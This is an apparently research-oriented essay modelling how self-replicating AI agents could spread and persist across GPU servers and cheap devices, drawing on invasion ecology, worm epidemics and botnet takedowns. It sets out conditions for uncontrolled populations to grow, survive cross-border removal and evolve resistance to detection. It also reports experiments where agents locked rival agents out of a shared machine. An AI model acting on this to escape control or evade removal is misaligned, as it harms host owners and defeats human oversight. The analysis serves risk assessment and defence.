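For agents that run on GPUs, the difficulty of reaching machines is probably the limit at present, and much of that difficulty comes from the agents' low skill. In experiments, they often failed even on the easy targets. Millions of data-centre chips and gaming cards have enough memory for a mid-sized model, but nobody has reported a self-sustaining population on any of them. If a shortage of hosts were the limit, copies would already occupy a large share of the usable ones. If b is below m on real servers, as it may well be, doubling the number of GPUs would leave the population at zero unless it also made them easier to find.

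By the definition of H, a server that no agent can enter isn't a usable host, so H is small and hosts are scarce. But it is more informative to count such servers as hard to reach, because new software flaws and better agents can open them within days or months, without anyone building a new machine. For cheap devices, the shortage of hosts is real. Until a small model can do the whole job, H is close to zero for an agent that has to run entirely on a television box, however poorly protected the boxes are.

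On GPU machines, the main limit would change from the difficulty of reaching hosts to the number of hosts if b rose clearly above m. Suppose that an attempt takes a day, one in five succeeds, and owners take a median of 14 days to detect a copy. Then b is 0.2 a day and m is about 0.05. With 10,000 hosts, the population would have a ceiling of 7,500 copies and reach half of that after about two months. From then on, the number of hosts would matter more than the number of attempts. A software flaw shared by thousands of GPU servers could make this happen much sooner, because agents would have many targets open to the same method, as the Witty worm did.

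If models small enough to run on gaming PCs became good enough, H could grow by millions, and the difficulty of reaching hosts would remain the limit for longer. Strict control of chips would keep H low, so a shortage of hosts would set the limit instead. Faster detection would raise m and could push a growing population back below the threshold.

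## Where does geography still matter?

In the population model, a copy in Canada can reach a machine in Finland as easily as one in the next room, and Palisade's chain of copies across three continents is consistent with this. But every copy runs on a machine with a physical location. If that location can affect how fast copies spread or how long they last, a model without distance is incomplete.

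### Radio range

Distance matters most clearly when the only route between two machines is a radio signal. Hu, Myers and colleagues (2009), in *WiFi networks and malware epidemiology*, simulated a malicious program that could spread only over the air between Wi-Fi routers. They took the positions of real routers in seven urban areas of the United States from a public database and linked any two within 45 metres of each other. In each area they kept only the largest connected group, which ranged from 998 routers in southern Indiana to 50,084 in Chicago. They averaged the results of 100 runs, each of which began with five infected routers and covered two weeks.

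An unprotected router took about five minutes to infect, and one with an older, weak form of encryption took days. Routers were immune if they used the stronger WPA encryption or had a password that the program could not guess. In every area, infections rose sharply within the first two days. After two weeks, the program had infected between about 10% and 55% of the routers that did not use WPA. San Francisco had the lowest share and New York the highest, with some 18,000 infected routers according to IEEE Spectrum's *What a Wi-Fi Worm Outbreak Would Look Like*. Hu, Myers and colleagues (2007), in *WiFi Epidemiology*, an earlier version of the study, put Chicago at 37%.

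Protection alone does not explain the gap between New York and San Francisco. Under the study's assumptions, a program that could reach every router would eventually infect about 60% of those without WPA in either city. The infection came close to that level in New York but not in San Francisco. The average router had about 24 others within range in New York and about 10 in San Francisco, where the infection kept running into dead ends. Among routers with no encryption and a factory password, 88% were infected in New York and 20% in San Francisco, so a router's risk depended heavily on its neighbours.

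Encryption had a threshold effect. When Hu and colleagues raised the share of encrypted routers to between 60% and 70%, the infection hardly spread, even though only 30% of the encrypted routers used WPA. They estimated that making 20 to 30% of all routers immune through WPA was enough to have this effect. A few immune routers at a narrow point can cut off a whole district from the infection, because no link is long enough to reach past them.

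The infection also spreads as a moving front again in this simulation. If each hop covers at most 45 metres and takes at least five minutes, the infection can travel no faster than 540 metres an hour, or about 13 kilometres a day. A town 100 kilometres away would be safe for at least a week even if routers stood all along the road, and a 50-metre gap between routers would protect it indefinitely.

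The result gives little direct evidence about AI agents. A router is far too weak to run a useful model, and the location data are nearly twenty years old, from a time when most owners left encryption off. Radio range would matter to an agent mainly for reaching machines with no other connection. An agent that can also use the internet needs only one infected machine in each city to start a separate outbreak there, much as the Bluetooth phone virus spread faster when it could also travel by message.

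Physical distance can also matter for malware that doesn't spread by radio. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, searched its own local network, neighbouring networks and the whole internet for computers to infect. Zhang, Zhou and Chain (2015), in *Hybrid Epidemics*, fitted a model to data from the worm's first day and concluded that none of the three methods would have caused an epidemic by itself. Computers on one local network are usually in the same building, so part of Conficker's spread was between physically close machines, while its internet-wide search carried it between buildings.

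### Delay inside a shared model

When several machines share one model, as Anthropic's television boxes did, distance adds delay. As Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, explain, each token has to pass through the whole chain before work on the next one can start. Little data crosses each link, about 24 kilobytes per token for a model the size of GPT-3, which takes two milliseconds at 100 megabits per second. The waiting is harder to avoid, since a signal in glass fibre covers only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the machines pass each token round in a ring, then

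time per token = time for the arithmetic + number of machines × one-way delay

The table applies this formula to three groups, using a one-way delay of half a millisecond within a building. Otherwise it counts only the time the signal spends in the fibre, so real connections would be slower.

| Group | Same building | 1,000 km between machines | 8,000 km between machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPU machines, 25 ms of arithmetic per token | 38 tokens/s | 29 tokens/s | 9.5 tokens/s |
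| 10 GPU machines, 25 ms in total | 33 tokens/s | 13 tokens/s | 2.4 tokens/s |
| 15 television boxes, 2.6 seconds in total | 0.39 tokens/s | 0.38 tokens/s | 0.32 tokens/s |

Measurements fit the first row quite well. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), a home PC produced about 39 tokens a second alone and about 11 when it shared the model with a cloud machine over a round trip of roughly 80 milliseconds. With a different cloud machine, the round trip took up 64% of each step. Guessing several tokens ahead raised the speed to between 13 and 17 tokens a second. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) reports 2.8 tokens a second for a model split into three parts over the public internet. Petals, built by Borzunov and colleagues, ran a 176-billion-parameter model at roughly one token a second on volunteers' machines,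 according to *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026).

The television boxes were slower than any of these, although they shared one local network. Their processors were so slow that network delay mattered little, so moving the boxes to different continents would reduce their speed by only about a fifth. Proximity therefore matters for fast machines. It matters most when the machines split each layer between them, which requires two exchanges per layer. At a round trip of 30 milliseconds, *PipeAxes* (2026) puts the added wait at 2.2 to 3.8 seconds per token, so this kind of splitting belongs inside a data centre.

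Delay lowers the placement rate b of a population of agents. A set-up that takes 100,000 tokens of work needs about 43 minutes at 39 tokens a second, two and a half hours at 11, and ten hours at 2.8. The distance that matters here is between the machines that share a single copy's model. A group in Europe can still start a new group in Asia without any penalty, as long as the new group's machines are near one another. But an isolated GPU is much less useful to a model that needs twenty-five of them, so counting chips overestimates H for large models.

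Some of this loss is avoidable because the machines can work on one task while another waits for the network. The system in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) is designed to increase total output for that reason. This helps a group with many separate jobs, such as trying several targets at once, but not a group whose next step depends on the last. Petals picks the chain of machines with the shortest total time, and if a machine drops out, it finds a replacement and rebuilds the lost state from stored inputs. A group built this way would be less fragile than one with fifteen machines that all have to keep working.

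### Where the chips are

Powerful hosts are very unevenly distributed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, as of October 2026, 72% of the capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. If those shares hold for the whole stock, about 12 million H100-equivalents are in the United States, 1.7 million in China and 3 million everywhere else. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

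Individual sites are growing too. The record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Huawei's centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

None of this slows arrival much, because people rent these machines from anywhere. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a system's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it. Concentration matters more after arrival, because one government or a handful of companies can act on most of the hosts at once. In the example with 10,000 hosts, b = 0.5 and m = 0.1, if 72% of the hosts are in one country and it closes them all, the long-run population falls from 8,000 copies to 2,240 if copies try only open hosts, and to 800 if they search blindly. In both cases, the population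 survives unless other countries act as well.

Usable hosts may be spread differently from chips. The big cloud companies probably guard their machines better than most owners do, so an agent that breaks in might depend more on the remaining 29%, while an agent that pays might find the big clouds easiest. Governments also don't know where every chip is, and they can't order a machine offline if they don't know it exists. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000.

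### Borders and removal

Police and courts act country by country, which can slow action against programs that operate across borders. Sality, a botnet active since at least 2003, had no central server that a single country could seize, because its infected machines passed instructions to one another. According to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026), Europol began supporting the case in 2017, helping countries remove parts of the botnet's infrastructure as investigators found them in different jurisdictions. The partners held weekly calls to coordinate in the weeks before the final action. On 31 August 2026, authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania worked with two private partners, the security company CrowdStrike and the Shadowserver Foundation, to redirect the infected machines' traffic, which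 cut the operator off.

Borders account for only part of those nine years. The botnet's design also made it hard to attack, and police may have had more urgent cases. Even so, nine years is far longer than the hours or days in which the agent populations in earlier examples double.

Ordinary removal probably did more than the police to shrink Sality. It had up to a million infected machines at its peak, but CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* reports just over 15,000 at the time of the police operation. If the two figures are comparable, about 98% of the infections were already gone, presumably because owners had cleaned or replaced their computers.

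The operation also left the program on the remaining machines. That approach stops a botnet whose machines wait for orders, but agents that carry their own model would keep running, as they would in an internet shutdown, until somebody cleaned or shut down each machine.

The number of countries involved would then matter much more. The Brussels Times' *Europol disrupts botnet funneling abuse material through home routers* reports that SocksEscort, a service that sold access to hijacked devices, had compromised more than 369,000 of them in 163 countries. Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026) reports that authorities from eight countries took part in the March 2026 action against it. Eight were enough because the service depended on servers. If each device could have continued by itself, the other 155 countries would have had to act too.

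The population model can estimate what share of new copies must land in countries that are slow to remove them for the population to survive. Suppose each copy places 0.2 new copies a day, and where a new copy lands doesn't depend on where its parent is. Cooperating countries remove a copy after three days on average, and slow countries take sixty. A copy in a cooperating country places 0.6 others before it is removed, so the population would die out if every country cooperated. A copy in a slow country places 12. The population grows if more than about 3.5% of new copies land in slow countries. At 5%, it would double about every four months, and slow countries would hold more than two fifths of it.

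Removal may also not last. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) describes how police disrupted StealC, a program that steals passwords, during an action week from 15 to 19 June 2026. Five months later, police took down another 102 StealC servers, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026). It is unclear whether the operators had rebuilt or the first action had missed those servers. Either way, one coordinated action was not enough, even with many countries cooperating.

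### Arrival and removal

Radio range and the delay between machines that share a model both reduce the number of new copies that existing copies can place. An agent can avoid the first limit by using an ordinary internet connection and the second by running a model that fits on one machine. The location of chips and the borders between legal systems affect copies after they arrive. When chips are concentrated, defenders can reach many hosts through a few owners, whereas legal borders help the copies.

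Which geographic factors matter most depends on the size of the model. A model of several terabytes needs many fast chips close together, so it would run mostly in large data centres, where a few companies and governments could remove it. A model that fits on one gaming PC can run almost anywhere, including in the countries slowest to act against it. Geography therefore does little to limit where small models spread, but it could determine where copies survive.

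## Which results of invasion ecology still hold?

Invasion ecologists worked out most of their results for organisms that travel a limited distance in each generation. Results that need only births, deaths and a supply of suitable sites should carry over to agents with little change. Results that depend on distance may fail, or may still hold if something else can replace distance.

### Fronts and long jumps

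The best-known result is that an invasion advances at a constant speed, 2√(rD) in the simplest model, but this requires offspring to settle near their parents. Hallatschek and Fisher (2014), in *The acceleration of evolutionary spread by long-range dispersal*, studied what happens when some offspring travel much further. They simulated a grid of sites in which occupied sites occasionally send a migrant that takes over an empty one. Their main example is a useful mutation spreading through a species, but they say the results also apply to invasive species.

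In the model, the chance that a jump is longer than r falls as 1/r^μ. Jumps ten times as long are a thousand times rarer if μ is 3, but only ten times rarer if μ is 1. The table shows how a population spreads on a two-dimensional map.

| Value of μ | How the occupied area grows | When the time doubles |
|---|---|---|
| above 3 | the radius grows at a constant speed | the area grows 4-fold |
| 2 to 3 | the radius grows as t^(1/(μ − 2)) | at μ = 2.5, the area grows 16-fold |
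| 0 to 2 | faster than any power of time, slower than exponentially | at μ = 1, the logarithm of the area grows by a third |
| close to 0 | almost exponentially | the logarithm of the area almost doubles |

Long jumps speed up the spread because they start new colonies far ahead of the main one. These colonies grow, send out their own long jumps, and eventually merge with the main population. The well-mixed model is the extreme case, in which long jumps are as common as short ones. Code Red was at this extreme because it tried internet addresses at random, while the simulated Wi-Fi program was at the opposite one because none of its jumps could exceed 45 metres.

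Agents that spread over the internet are much more like the Code Red worm, so they don't spread as a front moving at constant speed. Skill at placing copies also matters more for them. Hallatschek and Fisher found that when μ is between 2 and 3, long-run growth hardly depends on how fast each colony grows, because rare long jumps drive that growth. In a well-mixed population, the speed of spread depends only on the growth rate, so an agent that places copies twice as fast spreads about twice as fast.

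### Thresholds for growth and habitat

A population grows only if its birth rate b exceeds its loss rate m, meaning that each copy places more than one other on average before it disappears. This condition doesn't involve distance, so it holds for both agents and animals, provided the rates stay roughly constant.

Lande's rule that a species dies out below a minimum share of suitable habitat doesn't use distance either, but it assumes that some migrants are lost on unsuitable sites. It therefore applies to copies that search without knowing which machines they can enter, but not to copies that already know. Copies that rely on credentials instead need each machine they reach to give them access to more than one new machine on average.

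### More founders, better odds

A species is more likely to establish itself in a new area when more individuals arrive, a number biologists call propagule pressure. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) combined 56 studies and found this effect in plants, invertebrates and vertebrates, though it was weaker in plants. In 11 experiments that recorded whether each released group of animals survived, ten times as many founders raised the odds of success about elevenfold. Groups of around 10 tended to fail, while groups of around 100 tended to succeed.

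The population model for agents has a similar effect. A line that starts with one copy dies out early with probability m/b, so the chance that n founders establish a population is

E = 1 − (m/b)ⁿ

With b = 0.5 and m = 0.1, one founder succeeds 80% of the time, and extra founders add little. With b = 0.11, one founder succeeds 9% of the time, ten succeed 61% of the time and a hundred almost always do. The number of founders therefore matters most for agents that replicate only slightly faster than they are removed. If b is below m, even a large group eventually dies out.

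This formula assumes that founders succeed or fail independently, which may not be true even of animals. Suppose that a group of 30 animals has an even chance of establishing itself. If the animals' fates were independent, a group of 300 would fail about once in a thousand releases, but an elevenfold rise in the odds implies about once in twelve. One explanation is that animals in the same place face the same cold winter. The difference is only weak evidence against independence, because Cassey and colleagues chose the type of curve before fitting it.

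Organisms invading the same place share its weather, but copies of one model have much more in common. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their first code branch the same name. Agents that think so alike may also fail at the same step. Suppose that half of all networks can stop every copy of a model, while each attempt on the other networks has a 10% chance of success. If fifty copies tried to enter one randomly chosen network, at least one would succeed about 50% of the time. If all the attempts were independent, with the same average success rate of 5%, at least one would succeed 92% of the time.

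Founders don't all have to arrive at once. The National Academies' *Relationship Between Propagule Pressure and Establishment Risk* points out that any invasion with a non-zero chance will eventually happen, given infinite time. If people released agents ten times a year and each release had a 2% chance of starting a lasting population, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 18% in the first year and 87% within ten years. The 2% would change as agents and defences improved, but a few failed releases would be weak evidence about the next hundred.

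### The smallest patch that can hold a population

Skellam found that a population needs a strip of good habitat at least π√(D/r) wide to survive, and Kierstead and Slobodkin derived the same width for patches of plankton in 1953. The formula fails for agents because D is effectively infinite. Copies can still waste attempts on machines where nothing survives, which lowers b, but the width of the network doesn't affect how many attempts they waste.

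Chance can also make a group of hosts too small to sustain an agent. In a closed network with few hosts, owners will sooner or later happen to remove every copy before any copy places a replacement. With b = 0.5, m = 0.1 and every host occupied at the start, the last copy disappears after about 10 days on average with 5 hosts, about a year with 10, and more than 2,000 years with 20.

A minimum patch size therefore exists, measured in hosts, and it is small in this example. The 2,000-year figure is unrealistic, because an administrator who finds one copy in a network of 20 machines would probably check the other 19. Such correlated removal raises the minimum a lot. Access from outside lowers it, because copies elsewhere can spread back into the network after a clean-up.

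### Models that need several machines

In some species, small populations grow more slowly than large ones, or shrink, because individuals struggle to find mates or defend themselves. Ecologists call this an Allee effect. A single copy of an AI agent can reproduce by itself if it fits on one machine, but it needs partners if it has to spread its model over several machines.

For example, the 26-billion-parameter model Gemma could run on fifteen of Anthropic's television boxes but not on fourteen. Suppose a group always succeeds in adding a box every 71 hours, the fastest of Anthropic's estimates. If a box lasts 30 days on average, the group still loses boxes faster than it adds them and soon has too few to run the model.

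If a box lasts 60 days, the group still has a 43% chance of losing its first box before it gains a spare. If it does gain a spare, it grows to about 20 boxes and stalls, because losses rise with the number of boxes while the group's only model keeps working at the same speed. A second model needs 30 boxes, and the group can hold that many only if boxes last about 90 days. With two models running, it adds boxes twice as fast and can keep growing.

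The Allee effect also makes propagule pressure depend on the timing of arrivals as well as their number. A single-machine agent released fifteen times has fifteen chances to establish itself, but Gemma has none if its fifteen boxes arrive a year apart, because most of the early ones will be gone before the last arrives. The effect helps defenders too, since they can stop a group by removing enough boxes to break it up, without finding all of them.

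This protection applies only to models that need several machines. A population could avoid it by using a smaller model or one powerful host that runs inference for many weak ones.

### Barriers and outlying colonies

People who manage invasive plants often remove small outlying colonies first. In 1988 Moody and Mack used a simple model to show why. If every colony expands at its edge, a hundred colonies of one square kilometre together have ten times as much edge as one colony of a hundred square kilometres, so they spread into new ground about ten times as fast.

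The advice to remove outlying colonies first works only if growth happens at the edge. In the well-mixed model, every copy finds free hosts equally easily, so no copy contributes more to the spread than another. In an access network, some copies contribute much more, because their machines hold the only credentials for networks that no copy has entered yet. The advice then becomes to remove those copies first. Administrators can look for well-connected machines in advance, as Powell did, but only on networks whose credentials they can inspect.

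A barrier zone is a belt of land in which people kill every invader they find. It works because organisms that move short distances have to cross it. For agents, the equivalent boundary is the set of access links that connect one group of machines to another, and it has to include every link. In simulations by Moore and colleagues, a fast worm still spread when filters covered 98.9% of paths.

In Skellam's model, density falls exponentially with the depth of the bad ground. In a network, the equivalent of depth is the number of separate checks on each route. Suppose that copies in one network together make 100 attempts a day to enter another, and that each check stops 99% of them. With one check, a copy gets through about once a day. With two, a copy gets through about once every 100 days, and with three, about once every 27 years.

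Those times assume that the checks fail independently. If one stolen administrator password passes all three, the second and third add no delay. Agents also try again after each failure, and one success may be enough to start a population on the far side. A barrier that stops 99% of attempts but lets through one copy a day delays the spread by about a day.

### Which networks copies reach first

An invasion front that moves at constant speed reaches nearby places before distant ones. Diseases no longer follow this pattern because of air travel. Brockmann and Helbing (2013), in *The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena*, simulated an epidemic that started in Hong Kong and spread between 4,069 airports. Distance in kilometres explained 34% of the variation in arrival times. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, it explained only 4% of the variation among 140 countries.

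Brockmann and Helbing replaced kilometres with what they call effective distance. If a share P of the travellers who leave one place go to another, the link between them has the length

d = 1 − ln P

The busier a link is, the shorter its length. The formula uses a logarithm because probabilities multiply along a route, while lengths add up. The effective distance between two places is the length of the shortest route between them. It explained 97% of the variation in arrival times in the simulation, and the epidemic was a regular wave again when mapped by effective distance. In the 2009 pandemic and the 2003 SARS epidemic, arrival times also rose roughly linearly with effective distance.

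For agents, P would be the share of one machine's outgoing attempts that go to a given other machine. Suppose copies on A aim 90% of their attempts at B and 10% at C, and copies on B aim half of theirs at C. The direct link from A to C has a length of 3.3 and the route through B has a length of 2.8, so copies would most likely reach C through B. Like access, effective distance can differ by direction.

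The shortest route is a good guide when one route dominates. *Effective Distances for Epidemics Spreading on Complex Networks* (2016) extends the measure to networks where many routes matter, by averaging over random walks, and argues that it suits any weighted, directed network. An access network can be described as one. According to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, Helbing expected the original theory to help explain how computer viruses spread. Jamieson-Lane and Blasius (2020) gave that theory some theoretical support but cautioned about how well such methods predict real-world data.

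Effective distance doesn't depend on the growth rate, so defenders could rank networks by how soon copies would reach them without knowing how fast copies multiply. Nobody has measured P for agents, though. Login records show where people connect, but an agent looking for GPUs might go elsewhere.

A simpler measure may be enough if copies try all their access links and all links take about the same time to use. Hallatschek and Fisher's analysis of networks implies that arrival time is then proportional to the smallest number of steps from the start. The number of steps from A in the earlier network of seven machines is one such measure.

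### Does arriving first help?

Early arrivals often have an advantage over later ones in ecology. Part of this advantage comes from numbers alone. Suppose two equally capable populations of agents compete for the same hosts and one starts five hours earlier. If both double every 53 minutes, the first is about 50 times as large when hosts run short and takes 98% of them. If both double every 30 hours, like the Toronto worm, the first takes only about 53%. A head start is therefore still an advantage, but its size depends on how many times the first population doubles before the second starts.

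The other part comes from occupants that keep newcomers out. Anthropic's August 2026 report describes a relevant experiment, in which researchers gave three copies of one Claude model the job of rewriting the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. The agents didn't know about one another at the start. The researchers ran this 120 times for each model, for up to four hours per run.

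The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts and shut down one another's programs, and in many runs one agent won by locking the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Some of those truces came after one agent had locked the others out and then restored their access.

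The experiment shows that an agent can hold a machine against rivals, but not that the first to arrive wins. Anthropic reports no runs in which one agent arrived earlier than the others. The agents also had legitimate access to the machine, whereas a latecomer to a hijacked host would have to break in past whatever the occupant had changed, which would probably favour the occupant. Copies from a single population may not fight, because the conflict in the experiment came from incompatible instructions.

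### The verdicts

| Result from ecology | What it assumes | Verdict for agents |
|---|---|---|
| An invasion advances at a constant speed | offspring settle near their parents | fails, except where copies spread only by radio |
| A population grows only if births exceed deaths | steady rates | holds |
| A species dies out below a minimum share of habitat | migrants also land on unsuitable sites | holds for blind search, fails for known targets |
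| More founders are likelier to establish a population | founders succeed or fail independently | holds in changed form, with attempts as founders, but is weaker for identical copies |
| A patch has a minimum size | short moves and deadly surroundings | fails as a length, holds as a number of hosts |
| Small populations grow poorly (Allee effect) | individuals need one another | holds for models that need several machines |
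| A barrier zone stops an invasion | every route crosses the zone | fails as a line on a map, holds in changed form as checks on every access link |
| Removing outlying colonies works best | colonies grow only at their edges | holds in changed form, for copies with access to empty networks |
| Nearer places are invaded first | movement follows distance | holds if distance follows access links |
| The first to arrive keeps its advantage | occupants can keep others out | holds for a head start in numbers, untested for defending a host |

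### Choosing, sharing and upgrading

Even the results that hold assume that agents move and reproduce like plants. *Population genetic models for the spatial spread of adaptive variants* notes that front models assume dispersal depends only on distance and growth depends only on the current population. An agent can violate both assumptions. It can look at what a machine offers before deciding whether to enter, so the machines it picks may differ from the average machine.

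Agents can also share what they learn. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and discussed their work on a forum. When they ran on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the 266 flaws were in parts of the code that the separate agents had not searched. In the parts that both groups searched, they found about the same number of flaws per token. Sharing therefore seems to have helped the agents mainly by letting them choose where to look.

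In the population model, the success rate p could rise with the number of copies if each discovery reaches every copy, because a larger population finds more ways into machines and every member can use them. Growth could then be faster than exponential for a while. Animals also learn from one another, but one animal cannot pass a discovery on to its whole species.

Similar agents can also interfere with one another. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity, and the agents, which had no other way to coordinate, flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. A population that overloads a service it depends on, such as a store that supplies the model weights, could spread more slowly while most hosts are still unoccupied.

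Upgrades have the weakest parallel in ecology. Suppose 8,000 copies occupy 10,000 hosts, with a placement rate b of 0.5 per hour and a loss rate m of 0.1 per hour, and a mutation doubles one copy's placement rate. Its descendants would take about four days to reach half the population, because they have to take over hosts as they become free. If someone instead published a better model and every copy downloaded it, the whole population would change within hours. Such an upgrade could make a population that was dying out because b was slightly below m start growing again the same day.

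### Can agents evolve?

Those upgrades come from outside the population, but the population might also improve through natural selection. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that AI systems whose parts can undergo Darwinian evolution may emerge soon. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens in an open environment without human control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where one of the researchers works, adds that such systems could inherit traits their parents had acquired and improve by design, without waiting for random mutations. TechRadar covered the paper under the headline *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*.

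Their most relevant argument for a spread model is that incomplete control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In the earlier example, a new signature removed 99% of 10,000 copies. Suppose that 10 of those copies have an inheritable difference that lets them escape the signature. About 110 copies remain after the first clean-up, including those 10. When the population has grown back to 10,000, about 900 copies are resistant. A second clean-up leaves about 1,000 copies, 90% of them resistant. After the population grows back again, a third clean-up with the same signature removes only about 9%. The removal rate m in the model therefore falls even though the defenders have changed nothing.

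The example depends on differences that offspring inherit. Copies of the same weights file are identical, so the differences would have to be in the agent program, its notes or how it installs itself. The copies in Palisade's experiments set themselves up in different ways, but nobody has tested whether their offspring kept those differences.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, thinks the warning overstates how close such evolution is. He argues that people still decide which AI systems survive, much as farmers decide which animals breed, and that they select for helpful and obedient ones. Having many developers with different aims doesn't change this, in his view, since many separate breeders also produced today's dogs. He accepts that agents reproducing in the wild would be very hard to eliminate, because each attempt would favour the ones that evade it.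 But he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and security software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that the stakes are too high to wait for certainty. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues and by Air and colleagues as evidence that agents can already copy themselves and so could begin to evolve without control. They overstate this evidence when they describe Air and colleagues' agents as performing "unauthorized self-copying", because the researchers had given the agents that task. Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that the precautionary principle ignores the benefits people lose by avoiding a technology, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

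They disagree partly because they have different traits in mind. Boudry doubts that current systems have drives of their own, and thinks selection might need millions of rounds to create them. At one generation an hour, a million generations take 114 years. Resistance to a signature doesn't require such drives, and in the example most copies have it after two clean-ups, which are about eight days apart at the Toronto worm's pace. A population of agents could therefore become harder to remove long before it developed anything like a will to survive.

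Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure whether a system can "become a lineage". Their checks include whether it can start new instances by itself, whether changes to its instructions, memory or tools persist, and what decides which versions survive. Anthropic's tests on cheap hardware partly answer the question about persistence. The small Qwen model set up inference more often when each generation left notes for the next. The notes work as an acquired trait that the next generation inherits, but lines of copies did not compete in the test, so selection could not act on them.
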